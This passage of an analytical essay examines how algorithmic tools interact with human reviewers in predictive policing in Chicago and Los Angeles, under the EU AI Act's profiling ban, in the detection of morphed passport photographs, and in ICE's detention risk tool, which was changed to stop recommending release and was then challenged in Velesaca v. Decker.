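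Calls from residents weaken the loop because people report crimes even when no patrol is nearby. With equal crime and equal reporting, a steady flow of calls would eventually return the 60–40 split to 50–50. If district B really had twice as much crime as A, and the software gave calls and patrol discoveries equal weight, B would end up with 73% of patrols instead of the 67% its crime would justify. If residents of one district rarely call the police, the call data is skewed too.

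Ensign and colleagues propose adjusting the data before it enters the software, so that incidents police discover in heavily patrolled districts count for less. This would gradually correct for past falsification if officers had stopped falsifying records.

Their work builds on a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. In the simulation, the algorithm repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. This shows how the algorithm can behave when crime records depend heavily on patrols. It is weaker evidence about PredPol's use in Los Angeles, where police applied it to crimes against vehicles.

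### What the reviewers could know

In Chicago, any sworn officer could look up a person's score. Commanders could use scores to choose people for notifications that offered social services, and possibly for a programme of tougher prosecution. Anyone who received a notification could face harsher charges at their next arrest. The department did not supervise how officers used the scores, and its only training material for commanders described an outdated version of the model. One commander estimated that 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, but in the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

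Officers who read the files closely could have caught some errors. The inspector general found records that listed crimes dated after the person's death, and records that showed more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. Scores also went without an update from August 2016 until January 2019, which a commander could have noticed when a recent arrest did not change a person's score.

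A report of an arrest based on planted drugs looks like any other. The officers who were there know the truth but have good reason to keep quiet. A commander who pressed staff for better numbers may suspect that some records are false, but saying so would expose his own station. An honest officer in another district who sees only a score cannot tell whether the records behind it are false. The researchers who calculated Chicago's scores received the data without names, so they were also poorly placed to investigate individual arrests.

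Humans played a larger role in Los Angeles's person-based programme, which belonged to a project called LASER. Analysts in each police area read arrest reports and interview cards and gave people points. Under the 2017 rules, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, every recent arrest for a violent crime, and every recent incident involving a gun. Each "quality police contact" added one point. The area's commander approved a list of the twelve people with the most points, and officers then tried to contact or monitor them.

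The contact points could have created a feedback loop, since officers had instructions to look for people on the list and each encounter could raise their scores. Staff told the inspector general that only contacts involving a gun counted, which would limit the problem, but no document defined "contact."

In practice, the human part of the process was inconsistent. The inspector general visited eight areas and found that five chose people through informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points. Of 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Among the 255 with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Some areas had good reasons for adapting the programme, but an informal referral can introduce an officer's prejudice without leaving a record to check.

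The inspector general also compared the racial makeup of the active list with that of arrests for serious violent crime. Black people made up 31% of the list and 34% of the arrests, and Hispanic people made up 53% of the list and 49% of the arrests. This is some evidence that analysts and commanders did not add a large racial skew to the arrest figures. It doesn't show whether the arrests were fair, because a list drawn from skewed arrests would match them just as well.

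The programme's direct effect seems to have been limited. Officers failed to find the person in about 70% of their attempts to check on or locate people on the list. The department suspended the programme in August 2018, after community groups raised concerns at a public meeting.

PredPol's effects were also hard to assess, because the department's two systems for recording patrol time gave different totals. One showed 3,877 hours in the forecast boxes of the Devonshire area in 2018, and the other showed 901. The box with the most visits in January 2019 contained a police facility, so officers may have been logging visits when they came to work. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the president of the police commission asked the inspector general to keep monitoring whether the programme affected some communities disproportionately.

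### The police case and current use

Police have a reasonable argument for forecasting. Crime clusters in certain places, patrol time is scarce, and a department without software still has to decide where to send its officers. Its analysts use the same records and their own hunches, so the software should be compared with those analysts.

Researchers compared an algorithm's predictions of where crime would occur with those of analysts in a field experiment in three Los Angeles police areas and two districts of Kent, England. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the algorithm picked as in those the analysts picked. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from patrols that followed the analysts. A second study of the Los Angeles data found no significant change in the proportion of arrests that involved members of minorities.

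These are the best results for predictive policing in the American evidence, though some of the researchers had developed the algorithm. The arrest result suggests that the algorithm did not add bias, but if the analysts' choices were already biased, an algorithm with the same bias would also show no change. Person-based prediction has weaker support. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the first version of Chicago's list and found that it did not reduce gun violence.

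Chicago ended its programme in November 2019 and Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, but other uses of predictive policing have continued. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, the news site 404 Media found that the US Border Patrol runs predictive units that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass information to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. A local officer who acts on such a tip probably knows even less about its basis than a Chicago commander knew about the basis of a score.

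*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes police departments across the United States using AI to help draft reports, including from body-camera footage. If an officer misses an error in a draft, the error can become part of the data for later predictions.

### The EU's ban and its exception

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime using only profiling or personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

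In Article 5 of the EU AI Act, "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, not to whether a person takes part, as it does in rules on automated decisions. If software rates someone a likely terrorist from age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car, an officer's signature does not make the system legal. The European Commission says in non-binding guidelines that any additional basis for the prediction must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

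The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, police who know that two suspects have discussed buying weapons in online chats may use software to help assess the risk of an armed robbery. An agency can't start with a score and look for a reason afterwards.

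This rule is stronger than just requiring a reviewer, and it might have ruled out much of Chicago's list. But it depends on the facts being true. A report of drugs that an officer planted looks like an objective fact because it has a date, a location and physical evidence. The exception protects people from false records only if the person making the assessment tries to verify them and can get evidence from outside the police file.

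Place-based prediction is generally outside the ban, so the two-district example would be legal. The ban can apply if software uses a neighbourhood's risk score to profile someone who lives there. The ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations.

Law enforcement systems that qualify for the exception count as high-risk, but the Act's human oversight duties for them do not apply until December 2027. Authorities can use other laws to stop a bad system before then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending. The probation service used it about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that OxRec relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases.

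## Morphed passport photographs and the examiners who check them

A false police report contains nothing odd for a later reader to notice. With a forged passport photograph, the applicant supplies the false input, and the official who has to catch it looks directly at the photograph.

A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people. If a passport office accepts one, both people may be able to use the genuine passport it issues.

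Officials have two chances to catch a morphed photograph. At the application desk, an examiner decides whether to accept it. She may have the applicant's earlier pictures for comparison if the passport is a renewal, but may have nothing if it is a first passport. At the border, an officer compares the passport photograph with the traveller's face. A passport office can also use software to search past applicants' photographs for faces that match the new one. At some airports, an automated gate photographs the traveller, calculates how similar the picture is to the one in the passport, and opens if the score is high enough.

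Better face matching software hasn't solved the problem, because the software measures resemblance and a morph resembles both people blended into it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software, and Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026) reports that the most accurate programs are still highly susceptible to morphs. Over seven years they became much better at recognising people, but hardly any better at resisting morphs.

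Nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance for agencies, that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration checks. At a NIST conference, 10 of 112 survey respondents reported seeing more than 200 morphing attacks in 2024, and another six reported at least 50, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* (2025). Conference attendees are hardly typical, and they could count only the morphs that someone had caught.

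Generative AI is making these forgeries cheaper and less flawed. Kiran Raja, a Norwegian researcher, said at a workshop in May 2026 that the newest AI-made morphs lack flaws that gave older ones away, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

### Matching ordinary faces

How well officials match unaltered photographs to the people in front of them provides a baseline for the harder task of spotting morphs. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested this matching at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students took turns presenting a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop for ten seconds, and decided whether it showed the student.

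The photographs were only a few days old. Each false photograph showed the person in a small and varied group of students who looked most like the person being checked, so a real impostor could probably have found a closer match. Even so, the officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs, this time mostly taken at least two years apart. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. On a standard face matching test, officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. Nearly all the officers had completed a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. Their length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests.

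White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely learn whether they were right. This seems plausible, since an impostor who is accepted has every reason not to reveal the mistake.

### Spotting a morph

In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (2017), Robertson, Kramer and Burton asked 28 university volunteers to act as airport passport officers. Each saw 49 pairs of pictures, one of a traveller and one in a passport, and decided whether they matched. The volunteers, who had not been told about morphs, accepted 68% of the passport photographs that blended the traveller equally with someone else, compared with 8% of those that showed a different person.

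A different group of 42 volunteers learned about morphs and saw examples beforehand, and they could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". With this preparation, they accepted only 21% of the equal blends, far fewer than the earlier group.

The result has not held up well with better forgeries. In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) used more realistic morphs and found that people were poor at identifying them and that training did not significantly help. Robertson himself was less hopeful about training at the 2026 workshop. According to Biometric Update, he said that a briefing improved results by only 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 68% to 21%.

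Unlike these volunteers, most participants in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) checked documents for a living. The 469 participants were professionals from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport and visa case handlers, document examiners and face comparison experts. Each judged 400 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was trustworthy, like a photograph from an airport gate, and the other might be a morph. In a second test, 410 of the professionals judged 180 single pictures without a comparison picture, as an examiner may have to at the application desk.

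The study's accuracy score averages the share of morphs people catch and the share of genuine photographs they accept, so guessing would give 50%. The professionals averaged 64.1% with a trusted picture and 59.0% without one. On single digital images, they missed 38% of the morphs and wrongly flagged 45% of the genuine photographs.

An official at work would probably make a different mix of errors. Two-thirds of the single pictures were morphs, and participants knew to look for them. Someone who expects nearly every photograph to be genuine will presumably need stronger evidence before calling one a morph, and so will raise fewer false alarms but miss more morphs.

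### Did experience or training help?

Scores varied somewhat by type of work. With a trusted picture, face comparison experts averaged 72.6%, border guards 64.7% and a group of 103 students 56.9%. Document examiners' scores did not rise steadily with seniority. First-line examiners scored 60.8%, second-line examiners 68.6% and third-line specialists 65.7%. Length of training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference in the trusted-picture test.

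Practice on the test itself looked more promising. Average accuracy rose from 57.5% in the first hundred pairs to 69.5% in the fourth. But all the pairs came from photographs of 48 people, so participants may have improved partly by getting to know the faces. They also saw their score after each hundred pairs, which is more feedback than most of them get at work, and Godage and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the result.

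The largest differences were between individuals. With a trusted picture, the best professional scored 99.5% and the worst about 20%, far below guessing. Both White and Robertson therefore favour choosing staff for their natural ability. An agency would need the right test, because among the 42 volunteers who knew about morphs, general skill at matching ordinary faces did not significantly predict who would spot them. Volunteers who were good at noticing that two ordinary photographs showed different people tended to be better at spotting morphs, but skill at confirming that two photographs showed the same person did not predict this.

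### Detection software

Software can look for signs of blending that people miss. In an August 2025 summary of its guidance, NIST distinguishes two kinds of detector. A single-image detector examines only the submitted photograph, while a differential detector compares it with a second photograph the agency knows is genuine, such as one taken at the border.

The best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs, but only if their developers trained them on images from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. The best differential detectors catch morphs more consistently, at rates of 72 to 90%, but they need a second photograph for comparison. Examiners who have only one photograph from a first-time applicant are therefore limited to the less reliable single-image detectors, although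 this is where agencies most need reliable tools.

Godage and colleagues ran two detectors on their pairs, and the results show how much the choice of software matters. One detector missed no digital morphs and wrongly flagged about 4% of the genuine photographs. The other also caught every morph, but only because it classified every photograph as one, which made it useless.

### One true flag in 1,430

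Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of which contain a morph, and its checks catch 70% of the morphs and wrongly flag 10% of the genuine photographs. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real number of morphs.

The office catches 70 morphs. It also wrongly flags 99,990 of the other 999,900 applicants, or 10%. Only 70 of the 100,060 flags are right, or about one in 1,430. An examiner checking 20 flags a day would see a real morph about once every 70 working days, and she would still have to recognise it. After three months of false alarms, she would have good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

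A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that one of the leading differential detectors catches roughly 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. In the same million applications, it would catch about 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest people, so about one flag in 140 would be right. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, an ongoing evaluation with results from January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a detector would flag about 3,000 honest applicants, but it would also catch fewer morphs than it does at a looser setting.

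Suppose examiners then review the 10,071 flags by eye, with a trusted picture to compare. In Godage's test of digital images, people making this comparison missed 39% of the morphs and wrongly flagged 37% of the genuine photographs. If their errors were independent of the software's, the examiners would confirm the flags on 44 of the 72 morphs and about 3,700 of the honest applicants. Their review would clear nearly two-thirds of the people wrongly flagged, but it would also let through 28 morphs that the software had caught.

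Ngan and Grother advise agencies to set the software's threshold partly by how many flags their staff can investigate. An office with little fraud and few examiners might accept more missed morphs to get fewer false alarms. They also recommend that examiners do much more than look at the picture again. An examiner can compare scars, moles and ears with older photographs, check the information stored in the image file, or ask for fingerprints if the passport contains them. She can also reject the photograph and have a new one taken under supervision. The new photograph gives her evidence that wasn't in the file, so she no longer has to rely on spotting signs of blending by eye.

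### Reviewing the machine's answer

At automated gates, staff may see the software's verdict before they form their own. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports experiments in which people judged pairs of faces labelled as a match, a mismatch or unresolved. Correct labels could make people more accurate, but they generally made more errors when the label was wrong than when it was "unresolved". This is automation bias, and it occurred even though people could see both faces on the screen.

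People also struggled with the cases that a gate sends to an officer because the software could not resolve them. Depending on the experiment, they recognised between 40% and 69% of the pairs that showed two different people.

A similar problem arises when passport offices search their databases. The software returns a list of similar faces, and an officer decides whether the applicant is among them. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested officers who review about 60 such lists a day, using real passport photographs. The officers made errors on about half the lists and did no better than untrained students.

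Human judgement can still help if an agency uses it selectively. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), from an EU-funded border technology project, says that combining examiners with an algorithm can outperform either alone. An examiner adds little when the algorithm is very confident, but provides useful information when it is uncertain. An agency would have to check that this works with its own staff, since the average professional in Godage's study did not do much better than guessing.

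### Whose genuine photographs get flagged

Screening for forged photographs can disadvantage one group of applicants. Suppose a tenth of the million applicants belong to a minority, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 2,000 honest people in the minority and 9,000 in the majority, so the minority would account for 18% of the false alarms. An examiner could clear every one of them correctly without noticing the difference, and the 2,000 would still have waited longer for their passports.

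There is good evidence that people find some groups' faces harder to match. In 2011, Megreya, White and Burton found that British and Egyptian participants were both worse at matching faces of the other ethnicity. An office whose examiners mostly come from one ethnic group could therefore make more errors when checking people from other groups.

Software is also less accurate for some groups than for others. In a 2019 evaluation for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. The size of the gap varied greatly between algorithms, and some of those developed in Asia did not have the same problem with Asian faces. The rate of failure to recognise the same person in two pictures differed much less between groups.

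This evidence is more relevant to missed impostors than to false alarms. If software often mistakes two people from the same group for one person, an impostor from that group will get through more easily. An honest applicant is affected by the opposite error, when the software fails to match two pictures of her. Differential morph detectors usually use face recognition technology, so they could have either weakness, but an agency would have to measure its detector's false alarms by group to find out.

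The human experiments on morphs cannot settle the question. Robertson and colleagues showed their volunteers faces from a database of only white people. Godage and colleagues photographed a more varied group for their main test, but 28 of the 48 people were white and only three were Chinese.

An agency's settings can also create an uneven burden. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could skip the morph check for passports from countries that take photographs under supervision. This would reduce false alarms, but all the remaining ones would fall on travellers from other countries. The policy has a much better justification than the Dutch benefits office had for scoring citizenship, because the way a country collects photographs directly affects whether a morph can get into a passport. But border officers who saw only certain nationalities sent for further checks might conclude that those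 nationalities commit more fraud.

### Taking the photograph at the office

A passport office can avoid most of these problems by taking the photograph itself. Applicants then have no opportunity to submit a forged one, so nobody has to detect forgeries and no detector can wrongly flag honest applicants. NIST likewise calls keeping morphs out of the system the most effective defence.

Germany adopted a version of this on 1 May 2025. The interior ministry leaflet *Neue Regelungen ab Mai 2025 für Fotodienstleistende* (City of Dresden) sets out the new rules. Offices no longer accept paper photographs from applicants. An applicant can have a digital picture taken at the office for six euros or go to a photographer. The photographer uploads the picture, encrypted, to a certified cloud service and gives the applicant only a printed code, which the office uses to download the picture.

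Biometric Update's *Germany rolls out biometric kiosks to streamline digital ID issuance* cites social media posts saying that terminals in Berlin were not working in the first week of the rollout and that offices were still asking some people for printed photographs. According to heise online's *Digital photos only*, local authorities could accept paper pictures in exceptional cases until the end of July. By October 2025 the state printer's terminals were in about 5,500 locations. Biometric Update reports that offices took roughly half of August's pictures on site, while the rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. The on-site devices must always be in view, so many offices could not put them in their waiting rooms.

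The photographer's route is convenient, especially for people who live far from an office, but it shifts some of the trust from the applicant to a business. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* warns that untrustworthy service providers and mistakes by officials can still let forgeries through, and that many other countries have looser rules. These gaps are real, although the institute develops software to detect manipulated images and so has an interest in saying that detection is still necessary.

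Supervised photography also does not prevent the older fraud of applying in another person's name. The photograph will be genuine but show the wrong person, so an officer or a program must still compare it with an earlier one. That task is similar to the one White's officers found difficult.

The same approach could work for other documents. The rent office could get a claimant's income directly from the tax authority instead of asking a caseworker to judge whether a payslip is genuine. This would matter more as AI tools make convincing payslips easier to produce. It would also help small family firms whose handwritten payslips look suspicious to software, if the tax records are correct and the claimant can challenge them.

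The change will take years to have its full effect on passports. A German adult's passport is usually valid for ten years, so border officers could see photographs from before the new rules until 2035.

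## The US immigration detention tool that was reprogrammed to stop recommending release

In US immigration detention, the agency itself changed the decision system and its own staff reviewed the output, so no outsider had to deceive the agency, as a passport forger does with a false picture.

When Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it believes has no right to stay in the United States, it has about two days to decide whether to hold that person while the deportation case proceeds. Congress requires detention for some groups, including people with certain convictions. For everyone else, the rules require ICE to decide case by case, based on whether the person is likely to flee or endanger the public. Since 2013, ICE staff have made these decisions with advice from a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which has scored at least 350,000 people in a typical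 year.

### How the tool scored people

*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring rules for the first time. One of the tool's two scores, for public safety, came mostly from criminal records. In the first version, the charge or conviction behind an arrest added 2 points for an offence of low severity, 4 for moderate, 6 for high and 7 for the gravest offences, such as murder. Older convictions could count for less. A total of up to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium and 12 or more high.

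The flight score came mostly from an interview. Having no stable address added 2 points. Ties to the country lowered the score, by 2 points for a spouse or child who was a US citizen and by 1 point each for a lawyer, a work permit, living with close family, and six months at the same address. A total of −5 or lower meant low risk, and 2 or higher meant high risk.

The tool then recommended release under supervision if both levels were low, and detention with the option of bond if either was high. Bond is a sum the person pays to be released and loses if they don't appear in court. The tool referred the cases in between to a supervisor without a recommendation. It recommended detention without bond for people it classed as subject to mandatory detention.

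An ICE officer entered the data, asked the interview questions and recorded whether she agreed with the result. A supervisor made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the person's name, age, citizenship, country of birth, risk levels and recommendation. Supervisors could open the individual factors but did not have to. They had to give a written reason for overriding the tool's recommendation, but not for deciding a case the tool had referred to them.

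Some of the scores had little to do with danger. In deciding whether to detain someone, the tool added 7 points for a drunk driving charge, as many as for murder, even without a conviction. When it scored the same offence again to decide how secure a facility a detainee needed, it used the ordinary severity level, which was low at first. Evans and Koulish attribute this discrepancy to the government's enforcement priorities. A supervisor who saw only "medium risk" would not have known about it.

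The rules also contained what looks like a mistake. The tool treated violating a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. Evans and Koulish think the error may have led to thousands of people being detained without bond. A supervisor who knew the statute well could have caught this error from a single file.

### How overrides changed the tool

Evans and Koulish found 19 versions of the tool from its first four years. Early in 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of its recommendations. The records show no sign that ICE checked whether the tool or the supervisors were right, for example by finding out how many people rated low risk had fled or committed crimes after release. In January 2014, ICE changed the scores instead, and told its field offices that the new version would better match their actual decisions and reduce the need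 for overrides.

A recent conviction for possessing drugs, for example, went from 2 points to 4, while the upper limit for low risk fell from 4 points to 3. So someone with only that conviction moved from low to medium risk. If the person also had a low flight score, the tool now referred the case to a supervisor, who could order detention without having to explain it.

Not every change made the tool stricter. The 2014 version gave more weight to family ties and less to petty theft, and a later one stopped counting most traffic offences. But ICE was also trying to reduce overrides, and Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found that staff disagreed more often with low risk ratings than with high ones. An agency that edits its software to reduce this disagreement will tend to make it harsher. In this feedback loop, staff reject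 lenient recommendations, the developers remove some of them, and the override rate falls, which makes the tool look more accurate.

Staff could have had good reasons to disagree with the tool, because they knew things it ignored. But most of the missing factors that ICE listed, such as having arrived as a child, a long lawful stay or eligibility for a victim's visa, were reasons to release someone.

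In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE rewrote the flight score to match a new policy of concentrating on recent arrivals. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high flight risk. The first version would have given −6, a low risk, to a man with no criminal record who lived with his wife, a US citizen, had been at the same address for a year, and had a lawyer and a work permit. It would have recommended his release. The 2015 version ignored the lawyer and the work permit and took off only 3 points for the rest. He would have scored −3, still a low risk, if he had crossed the border in December 2013, but 11, a high risk, if he had crossed in February 2014.

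A government may reasonably give priority to recent arrivals when it decides whom to deport, but that priority doesn't make a recent arrival with a wife and a fixed address more likely to run away. The 2015 version also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

### The change of 5 June 2017

Under President Trump, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations on 5 June 2017. Even for a person with the lowest possible scores, the tool could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. This is a very simple form of programmed bias. ICE also changed the flight scores and cut referrals by two-thirds, so that the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

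*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that the change reduced releases, including releases on bond, from around 10% of officials' decisions to around 5%. At 350,000 decisions a year, that would mean about 17,500 fewer releases.

The study uses a method called regression discontinuity in time. ICE was becoming stricter throughout 2017, so a comparison of average release rates before and after June would mix the effect of the software with the general trend. The method fits one trend line to the decisions before the change and another to those after it, and measures the gap between the lines on the day itself. In its simplest form, the equation is

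release = a + τ × after + b × days + c × (after × days) + error

Here "days" is the number of days since 5 June 2017, negative for earlier dates, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The key number is τ, the sudden jump in the release rate. Suppose the rate fell by half a percentage point a month all year and also dropped from 10% to 5% on the day of the change. It would average 11.5% over the six months before and 3.5% over the six months after, a difference of 8 points, but the software change would account for only 5 of them.

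The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same moment. The new president's order on immigration enforcement came in January and the department's instructions in February, too early to cause a jump in June. A private instruction to staff in the same week is harder to rule out, and immigrants' lawyers later alleged that ICE's New York office adopted such a policy, unannounced, at around that time. Still, a sharp break on the day of a software update is good evidence that the update contributed to it.

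### Reviewers who deferred in one direction

After the change, officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool now recommended detention for many people it would previously have released or referred. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release people, which undid part of the officers' small correction.

Officers' decisions before the change look closer to selective adherence than to automation bias. Hausman reports that they had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. People who simply trusted a computer would have accepted both. Judges in criminal bail cases also depart from such tools, but Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override a recommendation to detain. He suggests that ICE officers, who answer to their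 superiors, may lack the independence to do so.

The old recommendations must still have had some effect, because removing them made a noticeable difference. The cut in referrals may have mattered as much as the loss of the release option. In early 2013 the tool recommended release in only 0.8% of cases nationally, but supervisors released 10% of people. Most of those releases must have come from other cases, including the 20% that the tool referred without a recommendation, where an official could release someone without contradicting it. Hausman could not separate the effects of the new flight scores from those of the new recommendations.

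The data also contain no demographic information, so the study shows a skew towards detention but cannot show whether nationalities or racial groups were treated differently. Such a difference may exist, since supervisors could see each person's citizenship and country of birth.

### The lowest-risk cases in New York

Records from ICE's New York office show more clearly what supervisors did when they were free to choose. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for a court case, Hausman (2020) counted the recommendations and final decisions for people the tool rated low risk on both scores.

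| Year | People rated low risk on both scores | Tool recommended release | Tool referred to supervisor | Tool recommended detention | Staff released or offered bond | Staff detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 0 | 95 | 85 | 66 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 96 | 215 | 116 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 1 | 44 | 30 | 94 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 31 | 47 | 66 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 24 | 36 | 208 |
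| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 19 | 5 | 158 |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 62 | 8 | 3 | 67 |

The 2013 figures are the best evidence that human review can make outcomes less harsh than a tool's recommendations. Staff released or offered bond to 85 people although the tool had recommended release for only 56, so at least 29 people were released or offered bond against its recommendation. By 2015 staff were stricter than the tool, releasing or offering bond to only 30 people when it had recommended release for 79.

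It is hard to blame the software alone for the detentions in 2018. It recommended detention for 19 of the 163 people and left the other 144 to a supervisor. Staff detained 158, so at least 139 people were held without bond even though the tool had rated them low risk and had not recommended detention.

Staff in New York had also become stricter before the update. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, looked at people whom the tool rated a low risk to public safety. Supervisors overrode its recommendations for about 15% of them in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, when the new version stopped producing the recommendations supervisors had been rejecting. Koulish and Evans conclude that the overrides helped bring about the new version. The timing and ICE's conduct in 2014 are consistent with that conclusion,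 but the same order from Washington could have caused both the overrides and the new version.

Unlike the reviewers of Dutch childcare benefits, these officials could easily have noticed the skew. Before the change, the tool had recommended release for 69% of New Yorkers with two low ratings. If it had kept doing so, the chance of five such people in a row getting no release recommendation would have been about one in 320. The office handled roughly a dozen of these cases a month, so two or three weeks were enough to raise suspicion. Anyone who knew that the tool had once been able to recommend release could have noticed the change without statistics. The reviewers had epistemic access and the power to release people. They seem to have lacked the intention to use that power, or the confidence that their superiors would let them.

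### ICE's defence

ICE acknowledged the change after Reuters reported it in 2018. A spokesman said that the agency had removed the release recommendation but that its staff could override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018). Staff formally had that power, but The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office had departed from the tool less than 1% of the time since 2017. That rate is a poor measure of what officials contributed. A supervisor cannot override a referral, so every decision to detain someone after a referral counts as agreement.

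ICE also said that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. In New York, it had not recommended bond in any of the 11,185 cases after 13 February 2015.

Some critics overstated the effect. Above the Law wrote that the change caused detentions to triple in 2017. If releases fell from 10% to 5% of decisions, the detention rate rose only from 90% to 95%, so most of the increase must have come from ICE arresting more people, especially people without criminal records.

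An elected government may change detention policy, and software is an efficient way to apply a policy consistently across 24 regional offices. That is a better defence of ICE than the one it gave, but the law calls for an individual decision in these cases, and ICE made the change without telling the public. It also kept the word "risk" for a tool whose recommendations no longer depended much on risk.

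### Velesaca v. Decker

People in detention had little chance of discovering the change. ICE didn't give them the tool's assessment, and neither their lawyers nor the immigration judges who reviewed their detention saw it. The judges were still a safeguard for the people who reached them. According to the complaint in the New York case, they granted bond to about 40% of the people ICE had detained. But a detainee had to ask for a hearing and could wait weeks or months for it.

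The New York Civil Liberties Union says it requested ICE's records on the tool in July 2018. In February 2020, it and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained without bond. The case is named after Jose Velesaca, an immigrant from Ecuador who lived in New York with his family, and Thomas Decker, who ran the office.

*Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein's written opinion on the injunction, records that ICE mainly denied having a no-release policy. But the office's release figures were evidence of one. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, it released about 16% of people and offered bond to another 13%. From then until September 2019, it released under 2% and offered bond to under 0.1%. On 31 March 2020, Hellerstein ordered the office to return to its practice before June 2017 of assessing each person individually,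 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

At the hearing, the judge said it made no difference whether the tool, the arresting officers or their supervisors had caused the shift, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?*. This was sensible, because the change in outcomes was obvious, and a court that had to decide how much of the skew was human and how much was programmed might never have reached a ruling. ICE told the court it had released about 100 people in 11 days because of the pandemic, which suggests that its staff could release people when their superiors wanted them to.

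The plaintiffs' lawyers later said that ICE had kept using the altered tool despite the order, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The two sides settled in March 2022. The settlement required ICE, for about three years, to consider release in each case and take into account any disability and the person's ability to pay bond, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). It also required training and written assessments.

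These obligations seem to have changed very little. In March 2025 the lawyers alleged a breach, telling the court that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). Later that year Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Newsday reports that, from the settlement to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and offered bond to 0.4%, even fewer than before the lawsuit. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so a change of government did not restore the old practice either.

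The judge ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by one day for every day that ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

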